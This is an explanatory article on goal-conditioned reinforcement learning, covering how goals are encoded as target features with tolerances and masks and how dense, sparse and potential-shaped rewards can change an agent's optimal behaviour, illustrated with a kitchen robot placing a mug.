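# Goals as target features of states: how goal-conditioned agents represent what they should achieve, and what this means for specifying objectives

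## Agents that are told their goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it moves towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. Usually the reward represents one goal, such as winning at chess, and the agent learns to pursue only that goal. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent to pursue many goals and gives it the current one as an input. This input is often a partial description of the state the agent should bring about, such as a block at certain coordinates or the agent itself at a certain point in a maze.

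### The parts of the learning problem

Suppose a kitchen robot with one arm must put a mug on a shelf. A *state* is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, including the mug's position, the angles of the arm's joints, whether the gripper is open, and where everything else is. An *action* is something the robot can do in one time step, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state after the robot takes a certain action in a certain state. The next state is uncertain because, for example, a wet mug sometimes slips. The *reward function* R assigns a number to every transition. The simplest choice here is 1 for the step on which the mug comes to rest on the shelf and 0 for every other step. Together with a distribution over starting states, these components form a Markov decision process.

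In the usual setting, the robot cannot inspect the reward function R, as Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) note in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of agents that set their own goals. The robot only receives the reward for each transition it goes through.

The robot chooses its actions using its *policy*, π, which Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. Training looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the total reward over time. The return is usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for getting the mug to the shelf is worth about 0.61 at the start if it takes 50 steps, and about 0.13 if it takes 200. The robot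 therefore learns to move the mug quickly, even though the reward function doesn't include speed.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the discounted return that the agent can expect from there on, whereas reward covers only the present step. When the robot holds the mug a few inches from the shelf, its reward is 0 but the state's value is close to 1. When the mug lies in pieces on the floor, both the reward and the value are 0.

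Most algorithms work mainly by estimating values, because a robot with the right values would only need to take the most promising action at each step. Watkins's Q-learning (1989), a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If α is 0.1, the old estimate is 0, the step brought no reward, and the best action from s′ has an estimate of 0.8, the new estimate is about 0.08. Over many such updates, the single reward at the shelf raises the estimates first for states in which the mug is nearly there, and eventually for the state in which it is on the table.

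### One policy for many goals

Suppose all this has worked, and the owner now wants the mug in the sink. The robot cannot take the request. Its policy takes only the state as input, and the kitchen looks the same as yesterday, so the robot still puts the mug on the shelf. Somebody would have to write a new reward function and train a new policy for the sink, then do both again for the dishwasher.

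A goal-conditioned agent takes its goal as an extra input. Its policy is π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the current goal is g, and its value function is V(s, g), an estimate of how well it can reach g from s. When the gripper holds the mug just above the sink, V is high for the sink and lower for the shelf, though the state is the same. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a typical training objective. Each training attempt starts from a random state with a goal drawn from some distribution, and the agent maximises the expected sum of γ^t r(s_t, g, a_t), averaged over starting states and goals. An agent can score well on this average and still be poor at goals that rarely came up in training, and goals that never came up don't affect the average at all.

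Only the reward differs from one goal to the next. Colas and colleagues and the paper that introduced universal value functions, described below, both reserve *task* for a broader difference, in which the transitions may also change. For example, putting the mug in the sink instead of on the shelf is a new goal, while working in a kitchen with heavier mugs is a new task. Because the transitions stay the same across goals, it is reasonable to use one agent for many of them. What the robot learns about how mugs slip applies wherever the mug is going.

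### From Kaelbling's table to a single network

Colas and colleagues trace the idea to Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). Kaelbling, a computer scientist then at Brown University, wanted agents that could cope with goals that change while they run, and her example was a delivery robot that keeps getting new errands. Her method, DG learning, has no reward function. For every state s, action a and goal g, it stores a number DG(s, a, g), which is the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent takes action a first and acts as well as it can afterwards. If s is already the goal, the number is 0. Otherwise it is 1, for the step just taken, plus the smallest number available from the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. The agent picks the action with the smallest number. These numbers are temporal distances, meaning distances measured in steps.

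The algorithm can learn about every goal in this table from a single move. If the robot carries the mug from the table towards the shelf, the move takes one step whether the goal is the shelf, the sink or the dishwasher, so the algorithm can correct the entries for all of them. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling reports that DG learning with this addition needed an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning when the goals kept changing.

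DG learning needs a much larger table than Q-learning because every state is also a possible goal. With a thousand states and six actions, Q-learning stores six thousand numbers and DG learning stores six million. A kitchen has far more than a thousand states. Kaelbling addressed this by having the agent navigate by a network of landmarks. On a small grid, this version ran more than three times as fast and learned sooner, but its performance levelled off somewhat lower.

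Horde, an architecture that Sutton and colleagues published in 2011, gave each goal its own reward function, so a goal no longer had to be a complete state. It learned a separate value function for each goal from one shared stream of experience. But these value functions did not help with any goal that lacked one of its own.

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the whole collection with a single function V(s, g; θ), where θ stands for the adjustable weights of a neural network. They reasoned that goals resemble one another just as states do. A robot that has learned to put the mug at one spot on the shelf has learned nearly everything it needs to put it five centimetres along, but a table can't use that similarity. They first laid out known values in a grid, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found a short list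 of numbers for every row and column such that combining a row's list with a column's list gives back the value where they meet. Then they trained one network to produce the lists for states and another for goals, so that a goal outside the grid gets a list too. In their comparison, this was about ten times faster than training on the values directly.

In a maze of four rooms, the agent trained only on goals in three rooms and was then tested on goals in the fourth. It scored about 24% on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100%, so it generalised to the fourth room, but weakly. In a second test, on the video game Ms Pacman, each goal was to eat one particular pellet, and the network received the pellet's horizontal and vertical position on the screen as the goal. After training on 29 pellets, the network produced values for five others that looked much like those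 Horde had learned for them directly. The paper gives only preliminary impressions, without figures, of how an agent would behave using these values.

*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still describes it as standard to give the value function the goal as an extra input, and credits the 2015 paper with this formulation.

### What a goal consists of

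Schaul and colleagues wrote that they would "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from" and how to represent them. In most of their experiments, a goal was a state. Colas and colleagues address the issue, drawing on psychology to define a goal.

The psychologists Elliot and Fryer (2008) complained that their field used the word "goal" everywhere but rarely defined it. They defined it as "a cognitive representation of a future object" that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) quotes more of the passage, including their claim that the image of a future possibility influences what the organism does now.

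Colas and colleagues carry this over to machines more or less word by word. The organism becomes the learning agent, approaching becomes maximising, and the future object becomes the reward that the agent will collect. They then define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R). Here z is a compact encoding of the goal, and R is a *goal-achievement function*, which measures progress towards it and supplies the reward. (In the survey's box of definitions the words "or avoid" have dropped out. Nothing in the pair requires that, since R could just as well penalise nearness to something.)

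For the kitchen robot, z could be the coordinates in metres of a spot on the shelf, such as (0.40, 0.15, 1.50). R could be a function that takes a state and returns 1 if the mug is within two centimetres of that spot and 0 otherwise. z specifies which of its possible goals the robot currently has, while R determines what counts as achieving it. If R measured the position of the gripper instead of the mug, the robot could achieve the goal with the same coordinates by moving its empty gripper to the shelf.

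Suppose instead that the designer keeps R but changes the encoding, so that the spot on the shelf becomes "goal 17". What counts as success stays the same, but the robot is less able to apply what it has learned to other goals, because it can't tell from the label whether goal 18 is the next spot along or the far end of the kitchen.

The two halves are also used at different times. During training, the robot receives z and the rewards that R produces. After training, R is usually no longer used. The owner supplies z, the policy turns the state and z into actions, and the result goes unchecked unless somebody runs R again. Colas and colleagues say that the goal-achievement function and the policy both give the goal its meaning, because the function defines what the world looks like when the agent has achieved the goal and the policy determines what the agent does to get there. Nothing guarantees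 that the two agree. A policy that earned full reward in training may respond to z in an unfamiliar kitchen with actions that don't achieve the goal as R defines it.

Psychologists have an older dispute about goals. Ramnerö and Törneke write as behaviour analysts, who explain conduct by its past consequences and distrust inner images. They argue that the future has no objective features, so it is unclear what a representation of it would represent. They also report the view of another behaviour analyst, Baum, that the goal of walking to the city centre is a quality of the walking and not a cause of it. The argument about the future has little force against the pair (z, R), because R compares z with the current state and does not have to refer to a future object. Baum's emphasis on behaviour is harder to dismiss. As Ramnerö and Törneke observe, a person can talk about walking to the city centre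 and not go. Similarly, encoding a goal in an agent's input does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it, and whatever corresponds to Elliot and Fryer's "commitment" has to come from training.

The definition covers a choice from a fixed list of objectives, an instruction in words such as "find a red object", and a set of weights that balances several aims. It also covers the goal of having the mug at (0.40, 0.15, 1.50), where z is a target for some features of the state and R depends on how far those features are from the target. The agents in the survey's title choose their own goals, but in the standard setup engineers decide the possible goals in advance and write the reward function for each.

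The goal comes from a person who has an outcome in mind. The owner of the kitchen wants her mug on the shelf. Presumably she also wants it whole, upright, reasonably clean and still there tomorrow morning, with the glasses next to it still standing. The three coordinates specify none of these other conditions. What is lost when a person writes a desired outcome as target features?

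## A goal as a target in a space of features, and how reaching it is rewarded

A designer who wants the mug at (0.40, 0.15, 1.50) still has to decide how close it must be to count as reaching the goal, and whether to reward the robot for moving it closer. The behaviour that gets the most reward can then differ a good deal from what the owner expects, even when the coordinates are right.

### Features, target, distance and tolerance

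A *feature map*, φ, is a function that takes a state and returns the features that goals refer to. Describing the full state of the kitchen may take several hundred numbers, while φ(s) could be just the mug's three coordinates in metres. A *feature target*, z, gives the values these features should take. φ(s) and z are lists of the same length, so a *distance* D(φ(s), z) can compare them. The robot has reached the goal when this distance is no greater than a *tolerance*, ε.

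Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm on goals of this kind. The state contained the joints' angles and velocities and the objects' positions, rotations and velocities. The goal was only the desired position of a box or a puck, and an attempt succeeded if the object was within a fixed distance ε of that position. In maze experiments, φ usually returns the agent's own position. Colas and colleagues note that when the goal is an image, φ is usually a trained network that compresses the image into a short list of numbers.

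The tolerance can't be zero in a world of continuous positions and imprecise movements. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) point out in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works* that an agent in such a world never lands on the exact target, so it would never receive a reward for an exact match.

The designer also has to choose carefully how to measure distance. The usual choice is the straight-line distance, √Σ(φᵢ(s) − zᵢ)², which works well for three coordinates in metres. But if φ also returns the mug's tilt in degrees, a lean of five degrees adds as much to the distance as an error of five metres. An upright mug four metres from its target would then count as closer to the goal than a mug in the right place leaning by five degrees. To prevent this, the designer has to decide how many centimetres of error should count the same as one degree of tilt, and weight the features accordingly.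 Another solution is to check each part of the goal separately. Akakzia and Sigaud (2022), in *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks*, gave a robot arm a target position for each of five blocks, and an attempt succeeded only when every block was within range of its own target.

The target is also useless without a reliable φ. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) argue that a goal always requires a way for the agent to detect the effects of its actions in the same frame of reference as the goal. A robot that reaches for things, for example, needs a way to locate its hand in the camera image. If the kitchen robot's camera places every mug five centimetres too far to the left, the robot can hit the target, collect its full reward and still leave the mug five centimetres from where the owner wanted it.

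### A goal is a set of states

The states that satisfy a feature target form a set, {s : D(φ(s), z) ≤ ε}. All states with the mug in the right place count equally, whether the robot's arm is folded or stretched out and whether the kitchen light is on or off.

Rolf and Asada define a goal as "an equivalence set of world states" that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve as a result of its own action. States are equivalent when they differ only in irrelevant variables (their example is room temperature). The definition excludes two things that people often call goals. Getting as much reward as possible is not a goal, because no amount of reward would complete it. A sunny day is not a goal for an agent that can't change the weather.

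Strictly speaking, the equivalence holds only when the tolerance ε is zero, because then every state belongs to exactly one target. With a tolerance of two centimetres, a mug halfway between two targets three centimetres apart achieves both goals. This rarely matters in practice, but it means you can't tell from a state alone which goal the agent was pursuing.

Many states can satisfy a goal that fixes only a few features. Suppose ten yes/no features describe the kitchen completely, such as whether the mug is on the shelf, whether it is upright, whether the tap is off, and whether the glasses are standing. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A goal that fixes two features, "on the shelf" and "upright", leaves eight free, so 2⁸ = 256 states satisfy it. Each further feature that the goal fixes halves the number, and only a goal that fixes all ten picks out a single state. In some of the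 256 states, the tap is running and the glasses are on the floor, but the robot gets the same reward as in a tidy kitchen.

In another version of Akakzia and Sigaud's experiment, the features were yes/no facts about pairs of blocks. Five blocks form 10 pairs that may or may not be close together and 20 ordered pairs in which one block may or may not be above the other. This makes 30 features and 2³⁰ combinations, slightly over a billion. Only about 75,000 of them are physically reachable (two blocks can't each be above the other, for example), so filling in the 30 values at random would produce about 14,000 impossible goals for every possible one. The agents avoided this by choosing only combinations they had already encountered. An attempt succeeded when all 30 features matched the goal. Each goal was still a set of states, because no feature specified where on the table the blocks were.

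### Leaving a feature free

A plain target fixes every coordinate of φ. If φ returns all ten kitchen features, z must contain ten values, none of which can mean "either will do". The owner who cares only about the mug still has to choose whether the tap should be on or off.

The designer could remove the tap from φ, but then no goal could include it. In a small example from Andrychowicz and colleagues, a state is a point (x, y) and a goal is a value of x, so the agent meets the goal at any point on a vertical line. Nobody can ask for a particular y without changing φ.

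A *mask* sets which features count for each goal. It is a list m of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature that the target fixes, and the distance becomes √Σ mᵢ(φᵢ(s) − zᵢ)². The agent needs both m and z as inputs, or it can't tell whether a zero in z means that the tap must be off or that the tap doesn't matter. Without a mask, ten yes/no features allow 1,024 targets, each satisfied by one state. With a mask, each feature can be required, forbidden or free, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

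Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal, also uses partial goals. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) give the standard definition in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*. A state s is the set of all basic facts that are true in it, such as "block a is on block b". A goal G is also a set of facts, and s satisfies it if G ⊆ s, meaning that every fact in G is also in s. Facts left out of G can be true or false, so no mask is needed. Unlike a masked goal, a goal of this form can't require a fact to be false. Planners work around this with extra facts, such as "block a is clear", which is true only when nothing is on top of a.

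Ståhlberg and Geffner also tested whether using partial goals affects learning. They used hindsight relabelling, in which the agent trains on a failed attempt as if the state it reached had been its goal. If the goal is a tower of four particular blocks and the attempt ends with only the bottom two in place, one version of the method takes the complete final state as the new goal, including the positions of blocks unrelated to the tower. The other takes only the part of the original goal that was achieved, the bottom two blocks. They trained ten models for each version in each kind of problem, kept the best one, and tested it on problems larger than those in training. Of 1,500 test problems, the version with complete states solved 51.0% and the version with partial goals solved 82.4%. LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 80.8%.

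The partial goals also caused a failure. In one kind of problem, the agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If the gluten-free ingredients run out too early, the agent can no longer feed the remaining children. But some children have eaten, so the relabelled attempt counts as a success for a smaller goal. Ståhlberg and Geffner conclude that the agent got no training in avoiding such dead ends. The method also failed in a maze, because the goal was a single fact, the agent's location, and an attempt could not achieve part of it. The agent made no successful attempt in 120 hours of training.

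### Dense and sparse reward

The distance can become a reward in two basic ways, which Colas and colleagues set out in their survey. A *dense reward* rises steadily as the agent gets closer:

R(s | z) = −α D(φ(s), z)

where α is a positive number that sets the scale. (The survey calls this reward inversely proportional to the distance, but the formula is a plain negative multiple. Twice as far away is twice as bad.) A *sparse reward* is 1 when the distance is below ε and 0 otherwise.

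Many researchers use a variant of the sparse reward that gives −1 for every step until the agent is within ε of the target and 0 from then on. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their robot arm with it, and Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) still present it as the typical form in their paper on *ACDC*, a method for robotic manipulation.

Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes (training attempts) have the same length, because every return falls by the same amount. If the episode stops when the agent reaches the target, the effect depends on the discount factor γ. With γ below 1, an agent that gets −1 per step and takes T steps collects −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this is about −39 after 50 steps, −87 after 200, and −100 if the agent never arrives. This return increases linearly with γᵀ, as does the return from a single reward of 1 at the target,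 so the two versions rank policies in the same order. With γ = 1 the rankings differ. A single reward of 1 gives the same return to a robot that arrives after ten steps as to one that takes a thousand, whereas −1 per step gives them −10 and −1,000.

The penalty can also encourage an agent to fail early if something other than success can end an episode. If a safety switch cuts the power whenever the arm hits the table, the robot receives a smaller total penalty for hitting the table at once than for 50 steps of careful work. Ståhlberg and Geffner's setup prevents this. When the agent has no possible action left, they give it a dummy action that changes nothing, so the penalties continue.

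### Reaching the target and staying there

So far the episode has sometimes ended at the target and sometimes continued. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, show that researchers often treat this as a minor modelling choice when it can change the optimal policy. They compare three versions of the sparse reward:

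- With a *persistent goal*, the agent receives 1 − γ on every step it spends at the target, for as long as it likes.
- With an *opportunity window*, it receives a single discounted reward if it gets to the target within K steps.
- With *exact timing*, it receives 1 if it is at the target on step K, and where it was before doesn't matter.

Suppose the kitchen robot can either toss the mug so that it passes through the target spot on step 10 and then falls, or set it down there carefully on step 20. With γ = 0.99 and a long enough window, the toss receives a reward of 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91 and the careful placement 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83, so tossing scores higher. With a persistent goal, the toss is rewarded only once, with about 0.009, while the placed mug is rewarded at every step it stays on the shelf, for a total of 0.83. The target, tolerance and discount factor are the same in both cases. With exact timing,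 the toss succeeds if K is 10 and fails if K is 30.

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove only that the three versions have different optimal policies for some combination of environment, window length and discount factor. They also identify conditions under which the versions agree. In their example, an agent has to cross a river. It can jump, which works about 8% of the time from one of the starting points, or take the bridge, which is slower. If the window closes before the agent can cross the bridge, it has to jump. They assume that there are finitely many states and that each goal is a complete state, so their proof does not directly cover feature targets with a tolerance, but the same effect appears in the mug example.

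Andrychowicz and colleagues' algorithm runs each episode to its full length, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. This matters in a task where the arm has to hit a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach and stops there. The goal specifies only the puck's position. If the puck slides through the target, the agent briefly avoids the penalty, then gets −1 per step again. Because the episode continues, the agent earns more reward if the puck stops at the target, even though the goal doesn't specify stopping.

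Control engineers often state explicitly what the system must achieve. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) defines a goal set as a region that the system must eventually reach and remain in. The paper also warns that maximising return can conflict with reaching the goal set, unless reaching it yields a higher return. A dense reward may not prevent this conflict, even though it is highest exactly at the target.

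### A mug at a glass door

Suppose the shelf has a closed glass door. A mug pressed against the glass is 0.06 m from the target. To get it closer, the robot has to move the mug out of the way, open the door and put the mug inside. This takes eight steps, during which the mug is on average 0.4 m from the target. After that, the distance is 0.

With the dense reward, α = 1 and no discounting, pressing the mug against the glass for an episode of T steps earns −0.06T. Opening the door earns 8 × −0.4 = −3.2, then 0 afterwards. The two are equal when T = 3.2/0.06, or about 53 steps. In an episode of 50 steps, pressing earns −3.0 and opening earns −3.2, so the best policy is to hold the mug against the glass until the episode ends. More training won't help, since a robot that does this has already found the optimum. In an episode of 100 steps, pressing earns −6.0 and opening still earns −3.2, so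 the robot should open the door.

Changing α makes no difference because it multiplies both totals. Discounting can make the problem worse. In an endless episode, opening the door is worthwhile only if γ⁸ is greater than 0.85, so γ must be above roughly 0.98. With γ = 0.97, the robot earns the most discounted reward by pressing the mug against the glass forever.

The table compares the dense reward with three alternatives, again without discounting. The row for squared distance is for a mug that stays 0.4 m away for all eight steps.

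| Reward per step | Pressing, 50 steps | Opening, 50 steps | Opening is better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance | −3.0 | −3.2 | 54 steps |
| Minus the squared distance | −0.18 | −1.28 | 356 steps |
| −1 outside a tolerance of 0.10 m | 0 | −8 | never |
| −1 outside a tolerance of 0.05 m | −50 | −8 | 9 steps |

Control engineers commonly square the distance, which penalizes small errors hardly at all and large ones heavily, so the detour becomes even less attractive. Whether the sparse reward favors the right behavior depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10 m, the mug at the glass already counts as a success, so the robot has no reason to touch the door. With a tolerance of 0.05 m, it doesn't count, and the robot should open the door in any episode longer than eight steps.

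The tolerance of 0.05 m works because the glass happens to be 0.06 m from the target. If the glass were 0.04 m away, this tolerance would fail too, and someone who chose it before the shelf had a door could not have known that. It would fail because straight-line distance ignores obstacles. Temporal distance accounts for them, since the glass is eight steps from the target, but the robot has to learn it from experience.

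### Extra reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

With a tolerance of 0.05 m, opening the door is the best policy, but the robot may never discover it. It receives −1 per step whether the mug is at the glass or on the far side of the kitchen, so the robot can't tell from the reward whether it is getting closer to the goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues use a toy problem to show how hard learning can be when the reward changes only at the goal. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent receives −1 per step until the row matches a target row. A standard learning algorithm solves this for up to 13 bits, where there are 8,192 possible rows. With more than 40 bits there are over a trillion, and the agent would practically never receive a reward other than −1. A dense reward equal to the negative squared distance to the target row makes the problem easy,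 because every correct flip immediately increases the reward.

So there is good reason to add guidance to a sparse reward, but many natural additions change which behaviour is optimal. If the robot gets a bonus for every centimetre it moves the mug towards the target and no penalty for moving it away, it can collect more reward by waving the mug back and forth than by putting it on the shelf.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward, *potential-based shaping*, that avoids this. The designer assigns a number P(s), the potential, to every state. A step from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

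γP(s′) − P(s)

This extra reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Over an episode of T steps, with step t discounted by γᵗ, it adds up to γᵀP(s_T) − P(s₀), because the potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted with the same discount when it leaves. In an endless episode with γ below 1, the first term shrinks to 0, leaving −P(s₀). The agent can't choose its starting state, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount. When episodes do end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0. Otherwise the agent may gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

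For the mug, a natural potential is minus the distance to the target. Without discounting, the extra reward for a step is then the number of metres the mug moved closer. Carrying it from 1.06 m away up to the glass earns 1.00 in total, and holding it there earns 0. The robot loses some reward when it moves the mug back to open the door, but regains all of it on the way in, plus the last 0.06. Under the dense reward, the robot loses 0.4 on every step of the detour and never gets it back. Any loop, such as waving the mug back and forth, earns 0 in total.

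Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an extra reward on transitions does not have this form, it changes which policies are optimal for some combination of environment and ordinary reward. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another form safely, but can't rely on it in general.

Potential-based shaping does not guarantee that the agent will learn quickly. If the potential is based on straight-line distance, the robot still earns more at first by moving towards the glass, and the detour still begins with a loss. An agent that has never seen the door open has no reason to accept this loss. The ideal potential would be the value function, V(s, g), because the best action at every step would then also bring the highest immediate reward. However, training the agent would be unnecessary if this function were already known.

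Some dense rewards keep the right policy optimal for other reasons. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) proves this for a reward of −M(s, a, g), where M is a penalty that depends on the state, the action and the goal. The proof compares an action on the shortest path with a worse one. The action on the shortest path has a smaller immediate penalty and leads to a state with a higher value, so the shortest path is optimal. Straight-line distance does not meet this condition at the glass, where the first step towards opening the door has the larger immediate penalty. In an episode of 50 steps, the higher value of the later states does not make up for that penalty.

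### Why dense rewards can falter

Andrychowicz and colleagues reported in 2017 that hindsight relabelling worked better on their robot tasks with sparse rewards than with shaped ones, even though shaped rewards carry more information. They suggested that shaping is often "a compromise on the metric we truly care about", which is whether the agent succeeds. Lawrence and Mesbah offer a mathematical explanation.

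They write x for the state as measured from the target, so that x = 0 means the agent has arrived, and compare these two objectives:

exp(−½ Σ γᵗ‖xₜ‖²)  and  Σ γᵗ exp(−½‖xₜ‖²)

The first is the classic objective of control engineering, which adds up the squared distances and then takes the exponential. When nothing is random, the exponential doesn't change which policy is best, so this objective is equivalent to the dense reward with a squared distance. The second, called goal-oriented, takes the exponential at every step and then adds up the results. The reward at each step follows a bell curve that is 1 at the target and almost 0 a few units away. This is a smooth version of the sparse reward, with the width of the curve serving as the tolerance.

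If the agent starts far away and reaches the target after T steps, the first objective is a product that includes factors close to 0 from the early steps, so it is close to 0 however well the agent does later. The second objective is about γᵀ/(1 − γ). The early steps add almost nothing to it but don't lower it, and the score depends on how soon the agent arrives.

Lawrence and Mesbah's main theorem relates the two objectives through Jensen's inequality, by which the average of some logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. Here the average is over pₜ, the probability density that the next state is the target, given the state and action at step t, with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ that add up to 1. For a bell-shaped density, log pₜ is minus a squared distance plus a constant, so the average of the logarithms is the classic objective and the logarithm of the average is the goal-oriented one.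 The two are equal only if pₜ never changes, as when the agent sits at the target the whole time. Lawrence and Mesbah conclude that the objectives are equivalent near the target and lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere.

The inequality guarantees that a policy with a good classic score has a decent goal-oriented score, but a policy can do well on the goal-oriented objective and terribly on the classic one. Suppose pₜ is 1 on one step and 0.0001 on another, with equal weight. The average of the logarithms is about −4.6 and the logarithm of the average is about −0.7, so the classic score depends mostly on the single bad step. Under the squared distance, the eight bad steps needed to open the glass door outweigh hundreds of steps with the mug in the right place. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the reward is about 0.01 per step with the mug at the glass, almost zero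 during the detour and 1 per step with the mug on the shelf, so opening the door is better in any episode of nine steps or more.

Lawrence and Mesbah also show that in linear systems with random disturbances, the best goal-oriented policy strictly outperforms any linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller for squared costs, on the goal-oriented objective. The regulator is still optimal for its own squared-cost objective.

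One of their two tests was the double inverted pendulum, two hinged rods that the controller has to swing upright and balance. The controller had an exact model of the physics, nothing was random, and training covered 75 time steps. They tried each objective with two optimisers, the standard Adam and the newer SOAP. Only the bell-shaped reward with SOAP kept the rods upright consistently. The squared distance kept them upright briefly with SOAP and not at all with Adam. The bell-shaped reward with Adam showed "fleeting signs" of success, so the optimiser mattered as well as the reward.

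The other test was a simulated chemical reactor, in which the agent had to hold a product at a certain concentration without knowing the exact reaction rates. Lawrence and Mesbah trained agents under three conditions, ranging from a single fixed set of rates to a different unknown set in each episode, and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes with random rates. Agents with the goal-oriented reward did better the more closely their training resembled the test, while those with the squared distance did about equally well in all three conditions. Lawrence and Mesbah measured success as time near the target, using a bell curve like the one in the goal-oriented reward, so the comparison favours agents trained on that reward. This is reasonable if the operator cares about being near the target, but an operator who fears large deviations might prefer the squared distance because it penalises them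 heavily, even though that counts against it here.

The bell-shaped reward has two weaknesses of its own. It is nearly flat far from the target, so the agent has to plan or explore far enough ahead to "see" the goal, as Lawrence and Mesbah put it, before the reward offers any guidance. Someone also has to choose its width. If the width is 10 cm instead of 2 cm, the agent gets about 0.84 per step with the mug at the glass, and opening the door yields more total reward only in episodes of 49 steps or more, hardly better than with the plain distance.

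Wang and colleagues keep the reward sparse and use a bell curve to help choose which recorded attempts the agent trains on. The curve, which has a width of 0.2, grades each attempt by how close to the target it ended. With distances in metres, an attempt that ended with the mug at the glass would get 0.96 out of 1. The grade doesn't enter the reward, so the optimal policy is still to open the door. But closeness counts for more in the selection as training goes on, so the agent may train on many attempts that ended at the glass.

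## Target features compared with a list of objectives

The owner of the kitchen robot may only ever want five things from it: the mug on the shelf, the mug in the sink, the floor swept, the oven door shut and the tap off. An engineer could write a reward function for each, number them from 1 to 5, and let her pick a number. Colas and colleagues count a choice from such a list as a goal too. A designer can often turn a numbered choice into target coordinates, or the reverse, so the two are harder to distinguish than they first appear.

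### Four kinds of goal

The survey describes four kinds of goal. Each is a pair (z, R), as before, but they differ in what z contains and how R computes the reward.

| Kind of goal | Example | Encoding z | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed objective | Objective 3, sweep the floor | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | The third of five separate reward functions |
| Feature target | Mug at (0.40, 0.15, 1.50) | The three coordinates | One distance function for all targets, dense or sparse |
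| Yes/no constraint | "Put away any clean mug" | Usually a sentence, which a network turns into numbers | 1 if the constraint holds, otherwise 0 |
| Weights over objectives | 70% speed, 30% quiet | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 × reward for speed + 0.3 × reward for quiet |

The code for a listed objective is *one-hot*, with a 1 in the position of the chosen objective and 0 everywhere else. If the agent received the plain number instead, objective 4 would look more similar to 5 than to 1, even though the order of the list is arbitrary. One-hot codes avoid this because they are all equally far apart. In one system from the survey, the objectives are to reach different objects, such as a guitar or a key, and each has a reward function that gives a reward when the agent reaches that object.

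A yes/no constraint can leave open details that a plain target has to fix. For example, the survey's constraint "Grow any blue object" doesn't specify which object. Here R is a classifier that checks whether the constraint holds, and some researchers train it on examples instead of writing it by hand. The survey also describes a system in which a network takes the sentence as input and generates specific target features that would satisfy it, so the system can then measure distance as usual.

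Weights suit aims that the agent should balance rather than complete. For example, the agent Never Give Up maximises a mixture of the reward from its environment and a bonus for exploring. Colas and colleagues regard the mixing weight as its goal. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the agent pursues a single objective, so a list of objectives is a special case of weights.

### Rewriting a list as targets, and targets as a list

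The engineer can easily rewrite most of the owner's list as feature targets with masks. "Mug on the shelf" fixes the mug's coordinates and leaves everything else free, while "tap off" fixes only the tap. For "floor swept", she can write a test of whether the floor is clean enough and make its result a feature, with 1 as the target. This works for any objective that a yes/no test of the state can settle, but it doesn't save her any work because she still has to write the test.

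Rewriting targets as a list is just as simple if there are finitely many. The 1,024 targets for the kitchen's ten yes/no features become 1,024 entries. Positions are harder because there are infinitely many, but the tolerance allows a finite list to cover them. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) needed a finite set of goals for a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach points in a maze, so they laid a grid over the maze and replaced each requested point with the nearest grid point. If the grid is fine enough, a robot that reaches the grid point is also within the tolerance of the requested point. Their agent did better than all the agents that received the exact position in the smaller of two mazes, and about as well as the best of them in the larger one.

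A mug's position has three coordinates, one more than a position in a maze. Suppose the owner accepts an error of 5 cm in the mug's position and the robot can place it within 2.5 cm of any grid point. Every possible target must then lie within 2.5 cm of a grid point, so the grid points can be at most about 2.9 cm apart. A kitchen of 3 by 3 by 2 metres needs about 750,000 points. With two mugs, the list has about 560 billion entries. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that their grid would not scale to goals with many dimensions.

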